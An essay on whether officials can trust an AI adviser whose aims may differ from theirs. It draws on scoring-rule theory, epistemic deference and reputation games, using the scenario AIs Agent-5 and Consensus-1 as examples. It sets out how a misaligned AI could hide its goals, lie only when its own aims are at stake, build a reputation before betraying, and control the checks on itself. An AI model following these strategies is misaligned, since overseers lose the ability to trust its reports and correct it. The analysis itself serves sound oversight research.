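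In most of these tests, the models saw only unlabelled numbers and had little opportunity to reason. Giving them more context sometimes helped. Naming the country and start date reversed the effect for COVID-19, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

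A model's score on yes/no questions does not show how far off its numerical estimates are. On yes/no questions about the Freeciv games, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45, because a model that is sure a threshold will be crossed is not penalized further for imagining a value a thousand times above it. Advice often depends on the size of that value, so an official deciding how much to spend against a growing threat could pick the adviser with the best yes/no record and get the worst estimates of how large the threat will become. This danger is limited to certain kinds of growth, and Merrill and colleagues found no such reversal for influenza, whose outbreaks rise less steeply.

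Skill may also fail to carry over from one subject to another. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' rankings in Freeciv with their rankings on ForecastBench's data-series questions and found a correlation of 0.43. A good record on one is some evidence of skill at the other, but a model near the top on one could easily be in the middle on the other.

Good forecasters have failed most visibly at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. Some experts think these misses may amount to one piece of bad luck rather than several separate failures, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. Others think that the usual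 method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusts a little, works badly for AI. They think it works better to reason from a broad theory such as scaling laws, which relate an AI's performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

It matters which of them is right, because people would like to ask AI forecasters which policies would make AI safer. To get round the forecasters' scepticism, people could ask what a policy would achieve if superhuman AI arrived by 2030. But nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters can answer such conditional questions well, and whatever makes them misjudge the speed of AI progress may also distort their answers about its effects.

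### Choosing the aims

Even an official who knows for certain that mobilising in a tense year would cut the chance of war from 40% to 30% still has to decide whether that is worth the money, the disruption and the lost harvest. If he compares only the expected harm of each choice, he should mobilise when a war would be more than ten times as bad as a mobilisation. An official who thinks it is a hundred times as bad will therefore call up the reservists, while one who agrees with him on every forecast but thinks it is five times as bad will not. Nothing that happens afterwards can show which of them used the right number.

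An adviser that says only "mobilise" has chosen a number for him. It may have used his number or one that suits its own purposes, and its forecasting record would look the same either way. He can partly protect himself by asking for the forecasts and weighing them himself, but he would still depend on the adviser to tell him about all the consequences he cares about, including any it has reason to leave out.

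### Paying for good decisions

Economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to score or pay an adviser so that it does best by being honest. The Brier score, on which lower is better, does this for ordinary forecasts, but it can reward lying when someone acts on them. Suppose an official is choosing between two policies, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance, and will adopt whichever his adviser rates higher. Only the adopted policy produces an outcome to score. If the adviser is honest, the official adopts the better policy, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it claims that the better policy has only a 5% chance but gives an honest forecast for the other, the official adopts the worse policy, and the adviser's expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie improves the adviser's expected score but leaves the official with a policy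 that has a 90% chance of failing. He never discovers the lie because the better policy is never tried.

Paying advisers for correcting one another doesn't remove the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. Earlier experts have put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the last expert is paid for improving on their forecast for whichever one the company chooses. She agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind, where she has improved nothing, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting that forecast. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the difficulty is general.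 If a decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no rule that scores all actions the same way can guarantee that an expert does best by recommending the best one and forecasting its outcome honestly.

One fix is for the official to choose partly at random. He could adopt the favoured policy 95% of the time and the other policy 5% of the time, then divide the adviser's Brier score by the probability of the policy chosen. The forecast for the less likely policy is tested only 5% of the time, but its score is then multiplied by twenty, so on average both forecasts count in full. An honest adviser's expected penalty is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 whichever policy the official prefers, and lying about the better policy adds (0.6 − 0.05)² = 0.30 to it.

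The drawback is that the official must sometimes carry out the policy he believes is worse. Chen and colleagues proved that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if each action has some chance of being chosen. This does little harm when the decision is about a website's layout, but a government is unlikely to choose at random whether to go to war. Making the worse policy very unlikely is only a limited remedy. If it had a one in a thousand chance of being chosen, the forecast for it would rarely be scored, but would count a thousand times over when it was.

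The official can avoid lotteries by asking only for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues showed that he can reward a single expert for recommending the action he would most prefer, without any forecasts for the other actions. In 2020, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer worked out what form the scoring rules for such recommendations must take. In effect, these rules give or sell the adviser shares in the outcome. If the official values success at 100 and failure at 0, an adviser with a 1% share expects 0.6 from the better policy and 0.1 from the worse one, so it recommends the better one. By offering shares at a range of prices, he can also learn how valuable the adviser expects the policy to be. He can't reward it for honest detail beyond that without spoiling the incentive to recommend the best action. If there are several advisers, none should be able to bet against success, because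 it could then profit from a failure.

Shares require the official to put a number on how well things turned out, and that number must include everything he cares about. If he leaves something out, the adviser has a reason to sacrifice it.

Other schemes rely on a second source of information. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast a related quantity that people can observe whichever action they take. This works only if that quantity is a good stand-in for the real outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has advisers compete. The official believes the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action that then looks best. The advisers' scores add up to zero, so one can gain only if another loses. With at least two advisers, the official chooses the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which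 no adviser could do better by changing only its own forecasts. The advisers can't raise their combined score by colluding, but two copies of the same AI might still collude if they cared about something other than the score.

An adviser with its own stake in the decision is a harder case. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating the expert for what it loses when the decision goes against its interests, so it no longer gains by misleading anyone. To work out the compensation, the official has to know what the expert wants. This is feasible for an engineer who owns shares in a wind farm, but Agent-5 hides its goals, and no payment from the US government could match what they are worth to it.

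### Limiting what the adviser can influence

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI adviser whose goals payment cannot change. The AI wants either to help the decision maker or to hurt him, and he doesn't know which. He has historical data, so even a hostile AI must make claims that agree with the data to avoid detection.

In one example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the other 60%. The doctor gains one point for each patient he treats successfully and loses one for each he treats unsuccessfully. With only this information, he would treat nobody and score zero. He then gives the AI another fact about each patient, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how that fact relates to whether the treatment works. Suppose it works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. A helpful AI tells him so, and he gains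 0.4 points per patient. A hostile AI tells him that it works for nobody in the smaller group and for two thirds of the larger group. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim matches the success rate in his data. He treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 points per patient.

The doctor can't detect the lie from his data, because the data describe the whole population and the AI is advising him on which patients to treat. Fudenberg and Liang therefore recommend limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need the treatment, the doctor could give the AI a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest. A hostile AI could then get that 1% treated wrongly. It couldn't get the other 99% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them needed the treatment, which the doctor knows is impossible. The same limit would mean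 that a helpful AI could do little good.

How much to allow depends on the weight the doctor gives to the worst case, which he can think of as the probability that the AI is hostile. In the 40/60 example the best choices are these:

| What the AI may use | Best case, per patient | Worst case, per patient | Best choice if the weight on the worst case is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fact that separates 40% of patients from the rest | +0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
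| A fact that separates just under 20% from the rest | about +0.2 | about −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need the treatment, the middle option is never the best choice. The doctor should then trust the AI fully when the weight is below one half and not at all when the weight is above one half.

Fudenberg and Liang point out that their model covers a single decision and an AI that is either completely helpful or completely hostile. Agent-5, by contrast, helps officials with almost everything but works against them where its own aims are at stake. Over a series of decisions, the doctor would notice that his patients weren't recovering, unless the AI waited for a more important decision, as Consensus-1 does. The limit on harm also depends on every patient counting the same. A government that let an AI influence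 only 1% of its decisions wouldn't be much safer if one of them was whether to let military systems act without human approval.

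## When it is rational to defer to a more accurate adviser

An official who limits what an adviser can influence still has to decide whether to believe its answers to the questions he asks. Often he can't judge its reasons, and sometimes its answer contradicts what he already thinks. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The official has to work out whether the adviser is a better judge than he is and, if so, how much to defer to it.

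### What a layperson can go by

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson, such as a juror, who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The juror has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to settle the matter. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he might still use:

- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
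- agreement from other experts
- other people's assessments of the two experts, including their formal credentials
- signs that an expert has an interest in the answer or a bias
- the experts' track records

The arguments are of limited help because a layperson usually can't check the premises or tell how strongly they support the conclusion. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the layperson may infer that the first knows more, and Goldman accepts this as weak evidence. Goldman puts even less weight on quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. An official should put almost no weight on such answers from Agent-5, because it would presumably win the debate whichever side it took.

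Agreement from a second expert adds something only if she would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Goldman shows this with probabilities. The first expert's belief in a claim supports it by the ratio between the chance that he would believe it if it were true and the chance that he would believe it if it were false. The second expert's agreement multiplies this by another ratio:

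chance that she agrees with him when he is right / chance that she agrees with him when he is wrong

If she is a guru's devoted follower, she is certain to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so her agreement adds no evidence that he is right. Her agreement also adds nothing if she follows him only 40% of the time, as long as she is equally likely to agree when he is right and when he is wrong. A thousand identical copies of Agent-5 that all give the same answer should therefore count as one adviser. Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because the people who award them check that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they themselves accept.

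Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also have chosen to fund studies of more promising drugs, but knowing who paid would still give a reader reason to be careful. A juror can usually find out who is paying a witness, but an official has no comparable way to find out what an AI's goals are.

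Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. Someone who can't judge an expert's answers when they are given can still score some of them later, when they become easy to check. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether it works after the repair. Repeated successes of this kind are unlikely to be luck, since a doctor who picks the right medicine, for example, has picked it from tens of thousands.

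People can then extend some of this trust to others whom the proven experts have trained or recommended. Agent-4, for example, trained Agent-5. An official who inferred that Agent-5 had inherited Agent-4's abilities would be right, but Agent-5 had also inherited Agent-4's aims.

### Replacing your own judgment

If the record shows that an adviser is right more often than the official, some philosophers conclude that the official should stop weighing his own reasons. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the debate, calls this view preemptionism. Its best-known defender, Linda Zagzebski, adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She holds that the authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons. On the main alternative, the total evidence view, a person should weigh the authority's judgment as one strong reason together with the rest.

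The central argument for preemption relies on track records and runs roughly as follows:

1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than I am.
2. If I adopt its judgment every time, I will be right as often as it is.
3. If I keep weighing my own reasons, I will sometimes overrule it, and on those occasions I will do worse than it would have done.
4. So I do best if its judgment replaces mine.

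The third step is the doubtful one. It holds for someone who overrules the authority whenever they disagree, but someone who weighs both judgments properly may rarely overrule it.

Suppose an adviser is right on 90% of yes/no questions, an official is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the adviser is right and the official wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The adviser is therefore right in 0.36 / 0.42 = 86% of their disagreements, so an official who weighs both judgments will follow the adviser every time, as a preemptionist would.

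The two views differ here only in how confident they make the official. A preemptionist is always 90% sure. An official who also counts his own judgment is 86% sure when he and the adviser disagree and 93% sure when they agree. His average Brier score is 0.0887, slightly better than the preemptionist's 0.09. This fits the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's case against preemption. She argues that relying on the authority's word together with one's other reasons can be just as good a way to reach the truth, and in some ways a better one. In one of her examples, a person already agrees with the authority and has an independent reason for the belief. Discarding that reason would leave her with less support for a belief she will hold anyway.

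The two views recommend different answers only when the official has a reason on the particular question that is stronger than the adviser's word. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who calculated while training as a pilot that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the way by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński eventually followed him. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the trainee's reasons were good and that the instructor never considered them. Even so, the instructor's knowledge of the way may make him the better guide.

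Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, discuss a clearer case. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but you look up on a cloudless evening and don't see it. They agree that you should trust your eyes. They don't count this as an exception to preemption, because they think the astronomer no longer has authority over the question once you have a method at least as good as hers. Jäger objects that she would then lose her authority over the question even if you looked up and saw the comet, although her prediction was correct. Their reply also requires the official to judge on each question whether his own method is as good as the adviser's, which is difficult.

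How well he judges when to overrule the adviser matters more than which theory he accepts. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, and on one question in ten he knows something that makes him 95% reliable. If he overrules the adviser only on those questions, his final answers will be right 90.5% of the time. But if he also overrules it on another tenth of the questions, where he feels equally sure but is only 60% reliable, his accuracy falls to 87.5%, and he would have done better to defer every time. Preemption is safer for people who overrate their own reasons, but anyone who can tell when those reasons are good can improve on it.

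Preemptionists also warn against counting the same reason twice. If the adviser has already taken the official's reasons into account, he shouldn't add them to its conclusion as though they were new. In the numerical example, the two judgments would then not be independent. If the adviser's answer already reflects everything the official knows, their disagreement gives him no further evidence, and he should stay 90% sure that the adviser is right. Jäger answers that learning that an authority accepts your reason is some evidence that the reason is good. That helps someone who agrees with the authority. An official who has told the adviser all his reasons without changing its answer has little left to add, provided that the adviser was honest with him.

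Arnon Keren bases his defence on trust. He argues that trusting a speaker means lowering your guard, and that someone who still weighs his own reasons is taking precautions against being misled. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren's argument doesn't establish when full trust is rational. When an official doesn't know an AI's aims, the dispute is over whether it is rational for him to trust it fully.

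Jennifer Lackey raises the objection that bears most directly on bad advisers. A person brought up among white supremacists may sincerely believe that the group's leaders are likelier than he is to find the truth. Under preemption, he should then set aside the reasons that might have led him to reject their views. Grundmann replies that even a layperson can reject an authority on general grounds: other authorities disagree, the authority has made a logical mistake, or the claim conflicts with what is known in another field. Zagzebski likewise accepts that a patient should stop treating her doctor as an authority if he suddenly tells her to take 4,000 pills a day. But Jäger points out that a thoroughly corrupted community may offer no such warning signs. A preemptionist can insist that racist leaders were never authorities, because a real authority has to be better placed to know. This saves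 the theory, but it doesn't help a person decide whom to believe.

Lackey also writes about "predatory experts", who are competent but abuse the trust that their expertise earns them. Jäger's example is Larry Nassar, the national medical coordinator of USA Gymnastics, who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. In a later article, *False Authorities* (2024), Jäger distinguishes predatory experts from quacks, who wrongly think they are competent, and charlatans, who know they aren't. Hexsel, who defends a more limited version of preemption, argues that accepting it doesn't leave people at the mercy of predatory authorities. A track record can expose a quack or a charlatan, but it is poor protection against predatory experts, whose records may be excellent.

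One of Jäger's definitions requires an authority to be "able, and prepared, to help" someone reach the truth. The first step of the track-record argument, read as a claim about competence, addresses only whether the adviser is able to help, not whether it is prepared to.

### Adding honesty

On a yes/no question, let r be the probability that the adviser's belief is correct. Let h be the probability that it reports this belief, and suppose that it otherwise gives the opposite answer. Suppose too that it is no more likely to lie when it is right than when it is wrong. Its answer can then be correct in two ways: it believes the truth and reports it, or it believes something false and lies. Together these give

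effective reliability = hr + (1 − h)(1 − r)

With r = 0.9 and h = 0.8, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. An official who is right 60% of the time should still follow this adviser when they disagree, but the adviser will be right in only about 65% of those disagreements, compared with 86% for a fully honest one. If h falls below 0.625, the official does better using his own judgment.

The value of competence depends on honesty:

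| Effective reliability | Belief correct 60% of the time | Belief correct 90% of the time | Belief correct 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always honest | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Honest 80% of the time | 56% | 74% | 79% |
| Honest 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Honest 30% of the time | 46% | 34% | 30% |

When h is below 0.5, a more competent adviser misleads the official more often, because it is better at identifying the false answer. If he knew that h was 0.3, he could do well by believing the opposite of what it told him. An adviser that expected this could mislead him by telling the truth.

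A record measures only the combined result of an adviser's honesty and the accuracy of its beliefs. An adviser whose answers have been right 74% of the time might be completely honest and have correct beliefs 74% of the time. It might also have correct beliefs 90% of the time and be honest 80% of the time, or the other way round. A very good record narrows the possibilities. For 90% of its answers to be right, an adviser with better-than-even beliefs must have been honest at least 90% of the time. Excellent forecasts are therefore evidence of both honesty and competence on the questions in the record.

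But the rate h may differ from one kind of question to another. Imagine an adviser whose beliefs are correct 90% of the time and who lies only on the 1% of questions where its own aims depend on the answer. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.2%. An official would need about 8,600 calls to detect this difference at odds of 20 to 1, by the same method that gave 116 calls for telling 80% from 70%. On the questions where the adviser lies, its answers are right only 10% of the time, and the official would do far better to rely on his own judgment.

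Competence also varies between questions, but the official can often guess where it will be weaker, for example on unfamiliar subjects. To guess where the adviser will be less honest, he has to know what it wants, and it may have more reason to lie when more is at stake. If it has not yet had a chance to betray anyone, its record may contain no questions on which it had reason to lie. Evidence about its interests, the fourth item on Goldman's list, would be most useful for judging its advice on such questions.

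### Deferring to an AI

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be an epistemic authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, builds on Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) and argues that some systems could qualify. This is easier to accept if authority depends on being reliable and better placed to know, and does not require having beliefs or intending to communicate them. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that large language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) also denies that high accuracy gives an AI genuine expertise. Accountability matters in practice to an official taking advice, whether or not an AI counts as an authority. A human adviser who lies risks disgrace or prison, which gives the official some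 reason to expect honesty even on questions nobody has checked yet. An AI doesn't face these penalties, so he would need some other reason to expect honesty from it.

Lange rejects preemption for AI because he thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger in that case. People who see a system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. The system also shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake. And if it gives an answer without reasons, a doctor who sets aside his own reasons to accept that answer has none left. This last objection applies more to a program that reads X-rays than to Agent-5, which explains itself very well and gives its listeners plenty of reasons, although it chooses which reasons to give.

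Lange recommends a total evidence view instead. By default a user should defer to a system that has proved more reliable, but should withhold or revisit that deference on any of four grounds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

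In practice this comes close to preemption with exceptions, and preemptionists also allow exceptions in cases like the 4,000 pills. The important question is whether people could use these exceptions to detect a bad adviser. Agent-5's 2028 warning about Chinese weapons, together with its offer to build the response, is a hard test of this.

The first ground applies because nobody has seen Agent-5 run a real war, though it has proved itself in AI research, economic advice and simulated wars. An official could still argue that Agent-5 has succeeded at everything it has tried and works on every subject, so its domain has no obvious boundary. The second ground applies weakly, because Agent-5's few critics have only circumstantial evidence of its bias, and Lange doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

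The third ground fails because no adviser on the American side is comparably reliable. Each human critic is far less capable, although several independent critics together could carry more weight than any one of them. The more an adviser outperforms everyone else, the less this ground can restrain it. The fourth ground fails because Lange's wording covers reasons that an AI has overlooked, while a dishonest adviser can also leave out reasons that it understands. Agent-5 has almost certainly considered the commanders' worries about taking humans out of the loop and the suspicion that it wants power for itself, but it has decided not to help anyone think them through.

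The commanders would therefore have one good ground for withholding deference and one weak one. That should have been enough, since Lange holds that any one of the four grounds is sufficient. He also says that a system should be treated as an authority only if it has shown sustained accuracy in its domain, its reliability can be continually checked, and its users can detect when one of the four grounds applies. He expects few current systems to meet these conditions easily. Agent-5 would fail them by 2028 because it controls the checks, but the officials wouldn't know it had failed.

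Any such test also depends on the official's own judgment. According to its abstract, *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) deals with a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing things on its authority. An official who lets an adviser's word replace his own reasons about weapons still needs his own reasons to keep trusting the adviser. If he gets those from the adviser too, as OpenBrain's Committee did when it accepted Agent-5's fake interpretability tool, he has no independent check on it.

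### The case for delegating anyway

Refusing to rely on any adviser whose aims differ from one's own would also be a mistake, because people constantly benefit from such advisers. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the example of a financial adviser whose clients would rather not pay her fees, but still hire her if she invests well enough to make up for them. The paper examines when an AI is aligned enough to make decisions for someone who is unsure of both its aims and its abilities.

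Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its "reach", meaning the options and situations it has access to. They assume that both parties maximise expected value, which real people and AIs often don't.

One of their examples shows how accuracy and alignment trade off. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she should always open it, which earns her 2 on average. Bob can first look into a second box, which rules out one of the three values. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, this would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob has a private stake, because opening the box gives him either 4 more or 3 less than it gives Alice, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens it when she would want it shut, or the reverse. Her average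 falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If Bob's private stake were small enough, she should delegate to him.

Reach, meaning the options an agent has access to, can matter even more. In another example, Alice can choose only among three boxes, which earn her an average of 0.67 when she decides sensibly about each. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also choose two better boxes, and he earns an average of 1.9. Alice would earn more by delegating to him even if he kept 1 for himself each time. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she could gain from delegating even to someone who was trying to harm her, provided that his worst option was better for her than her best. They add that reach can also give an agent access to much worse options.

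Their conditions are far stricter for universal delegation, where someone is willing to hand over any decision. If the two parties share the same values, a 2021 theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues shows that this requires "total trust", which means that whenever Alice learns that Bob expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that Alice needs something close to perfect alignment. Whatever she learned about Bob's beliefs and values, his ranking of actions would have to match the one she would then have. The proof assumes a rich enough range of possible decisions, and much less agreement is enough for a narrower range.

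An official can use this argument to defend handing Agent-5 many ordinary tasks. If it runs power plants better than people do and its hidden aims make no difference there, refusing its help means losing electricity and money. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that someone could use trial and error to learn when delegation is worthwhile, and in their preliminary simulations a standard learning method found the best policy. They warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

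A rough calculation shows how quickly an adviser's record stops being useful as the potential loss from a betrayal grows. Suppose that an official gains 1 unit from each decision he delegates instead of making himself, and would lose 2,000 units if the adviser betrayed him. Delegation is then worthwhile only if the chance of betrayal is below 1 in 2,000 per decision. By the rule of three, he would need about 6,000 delegated decisions without a betrayal to establish that limit with 95% confidence, even if the adviser's behaviour never changed. If he would lose 2 million units, he would need about 6 million such decisions.

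The decisions also affect one another. An official might be right to let Agent-5 manage a factory, or sort the army's messages, if that were its only job. But an AI that controls the factories, the messages and the weapons can do things it couldn't do with any one of them, so the risk of each new delegation depends on what Agent-5 already controls. An official who assesses every request separately may never notice that he has come close to universal delegation, which Herrmann and colleagues would allow only for an agent with nearly the same values as his own.

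## How an adviser with other aims can build a reputation and use it

An official who hands over power one request at a time gives a misaligned adviser a reason to be patient. It can serve him well while the requests are small and wait to betray him until one is large enough to make betrayal worthwhile. Economists have studied this strategy since the 1980s, and intelligence services used it in the Second World War.

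### Honest until it pays to lie

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives he doesn't know. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the same things as the listener, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy would also claim to be a friend, so the listener can judge only by what the adviser does. Advisers become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, which gives an enemy a reason to act like a friend for a while. Sobel describes when the enemy benefits from exploiting the reputation it has built.

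The following example is much simpler than Sobel's model. There are two rounds, and in each the adviser knows which of two actions is right, while the listener on his own could only guess. The listener gains the stake if he follows a true report and loses it if he follows a lie. An enemy gains whatever the listener loses, and vice versa. The stake is 1 in the first round and 10 in the second. The listener starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, and after each round he finds out whether the report was true.

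Suppose the stake is 1 in the first round and 10 in the second. An enemy that lies in the first round gains 1 in total, because the listener then knows it is an enemy and ignores it. An enemy that tells the truth first loses 1, then lies and gains 10, for a total of 9. It will therefore be honest in the first round, and the same holds whenever the second stake is more than 2.

The listener learns nothing from the honest first round, because a friend and an enemy were both certain to tell the truth. The chance that he is dealing with a friend is still 60%. Even if he works all this out in advance, he is right to follow the second report, because it earns him 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while guessing earns him nothing. So the enemy's strategy can work even when the listener knows it, as long as friends are more common than enemies.

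A more suspicious listener, who puts the chance that the adviser is a friend at 40%, does learn from the first report. If enemies always told the truth in the first round, his estimate would stay at 40% and he wouldn't follow the second report, so an enemy would have given up 1 for nothing. If enemies always lied in the first round, he would be sure that any adviser that told the truth was a friend, and an enemy could exploit that. In equilibrium, the enemy tells the truth two thirds of the time. A true first report then raises the chance of a friend to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 50%, which is just enough for the listener to follow the second report some of the time. His trust grows because a third of enemies would have lied in the first round and been found out.

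### What quiet weeks prove

In *AI 2027*, the public trusts Consensus-1 more with each week that passes without incident. Whether this growing trust is justified depends on what share of misaligned AIs would have betrayed people by then.

Suppose people think there is a 60% chance that the AI is friendly, a 20% chance that it is misaligned and impatient, with a 10% chance of turning on them in any given week, and a 20% chance that it is misaligned but prepared to wait for years. Ten weeks without a betrayal should raise their confidence that it is friendly from 60% to 69%, and a year without one should raise it to almost 75%. After that, their confidence should hardly move, because they have practically ruled out an impatient misaligned AI, and a patient one would have behaved exactly as a friendly AI would.

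People's confidence in an AI can also grow while the danger from it grows. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI is misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would strike in one of the next 100 weeks, with each week equally likely. After 90 weeks without a strike, the chance that the AI is aligned has risen from 60% to 94%. But the chance that it will strike in the coming week has also risen, from 0.4% to 0.6%, because a misaligned AI would have only ten weeks left to strike. People would be right to trust the AI more than they did at the start, even though the coming week is riskier than the first.

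Consensus-1 is close to the patient kind. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it waits unusually long by human standards because gathering more power first can improve its chance of winning. It also loses almost nothing by being helpful, unlike the enemy in the two-round illustration, who loses something in each honest round. Curing diseases and ending poverty don't set back its plans, and they make people more willing to let it expand.

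In laboratory experiments, people make the same mistake about good behaviour. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), each sender advised the same receiver for twenty rounds. In every round the sender knew whether the answer was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver tried to guess as close to the answer as possible, and then found out whether the message had been true. In the main version, 20% of the senders were computers that always sent true messages. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's guess was from the answer. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

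About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, compared with the roughly 14% that game theory predicts if everyone is perfectly rational. This strategy earned more than the others that people tried, and most receivers who hadn't yet caught a lie were no more cautious in the fifth round. Out of every 100 senders, 20 were truthful computers and about 22 were people who would lie in the fifth round, so a sender with a spotless record at that point was about as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

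Ettinger and Jehiel attribute the receivers' trust to a simple error. The receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall. A receiver who assumes that humans have a 50% chance of lying in every round will think that a person has only a 1 in 16 chance of telling the truth four times in a row. Four true messages therefore raise his estimate of the chance that the sender is a computer from 20% to 80%. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the players reason this coarsely. The citizens in *AI 2027* seem to do so too, if they expect a treacherous AI to be about as treacherous in one week as in the next. Players who repeated the game learned a little, but a government might not get a second chance.

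### Lies that pass for mistakes

In these games a single lie exposes an enemy, because an honest adviser is never wrong, but real advisers make honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect private information, such as company insiders and investment gurus who can make misleading announcements to move prices in financial markets. Because even honest announcements sometimes prove wrong, the public has trouble telling whether a bad one was a lie, and opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

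One update shows how this protects a liar. Suppose an honest adviser is right on 90% of its calls. An opportunist knows just as much but deliberately gives the wrong answer on one call in ten, which makes it right 82% of the time by the formula for effective reliability. The listener thinks there is a 60% chance that his adviser is honest, and then it gets a call wrong. Honest advisers are wrong 10% of the time and opportunists 18%, so the chance that his is honest becomes

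(0.6 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.18) = 45%

In the two-round illustration, the enemy lost all its influence after a lie. Here it loses 15 percentage points of trust, which it can regain with six or seven correct calls in a row.

An opportunist that went on lying at this rate would slowly lose its reputation. A listener who starts with even odds needs about 100 calls on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the adviser is an opportunist. The number rises steeply as lies become rarer, to about 570 for an adviser that lies on 4% of its calls and to the 8,600 given earlier for one that lies on 1%. The listener never reaches certainty, because an honest adviser could in principle make any run of errors through bad luck. An opportunist can also track its reputation, lying when it is high and staying honest for a while when it is low.

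### Garbo

Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard from Barcelona, offered to spy for Britain in 1941 and was turned down. He then offered himself to German military intelligence, which trained him and told him to go to England. He went to Lisbon instead and made up reports about Britain from guidebooks and other public sources. In the spring of 1942 MI5, the British security service, brought him to London, gave him the code name Garbo, and paired him with an officer, Tomás Harris. They invented a network of 27 sub-agents. Harris wrote a long account of the case in 1945, which the British government later released.

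The two men had to give the Germans accurate information without helping them win battles. One solution was to deliver it too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but the British delayed it until it was no longer useful. The Germans regretted the delay and praised the report. In the two-round illustration, this would be like getting the credit for an honest round without giving up that round's stake.

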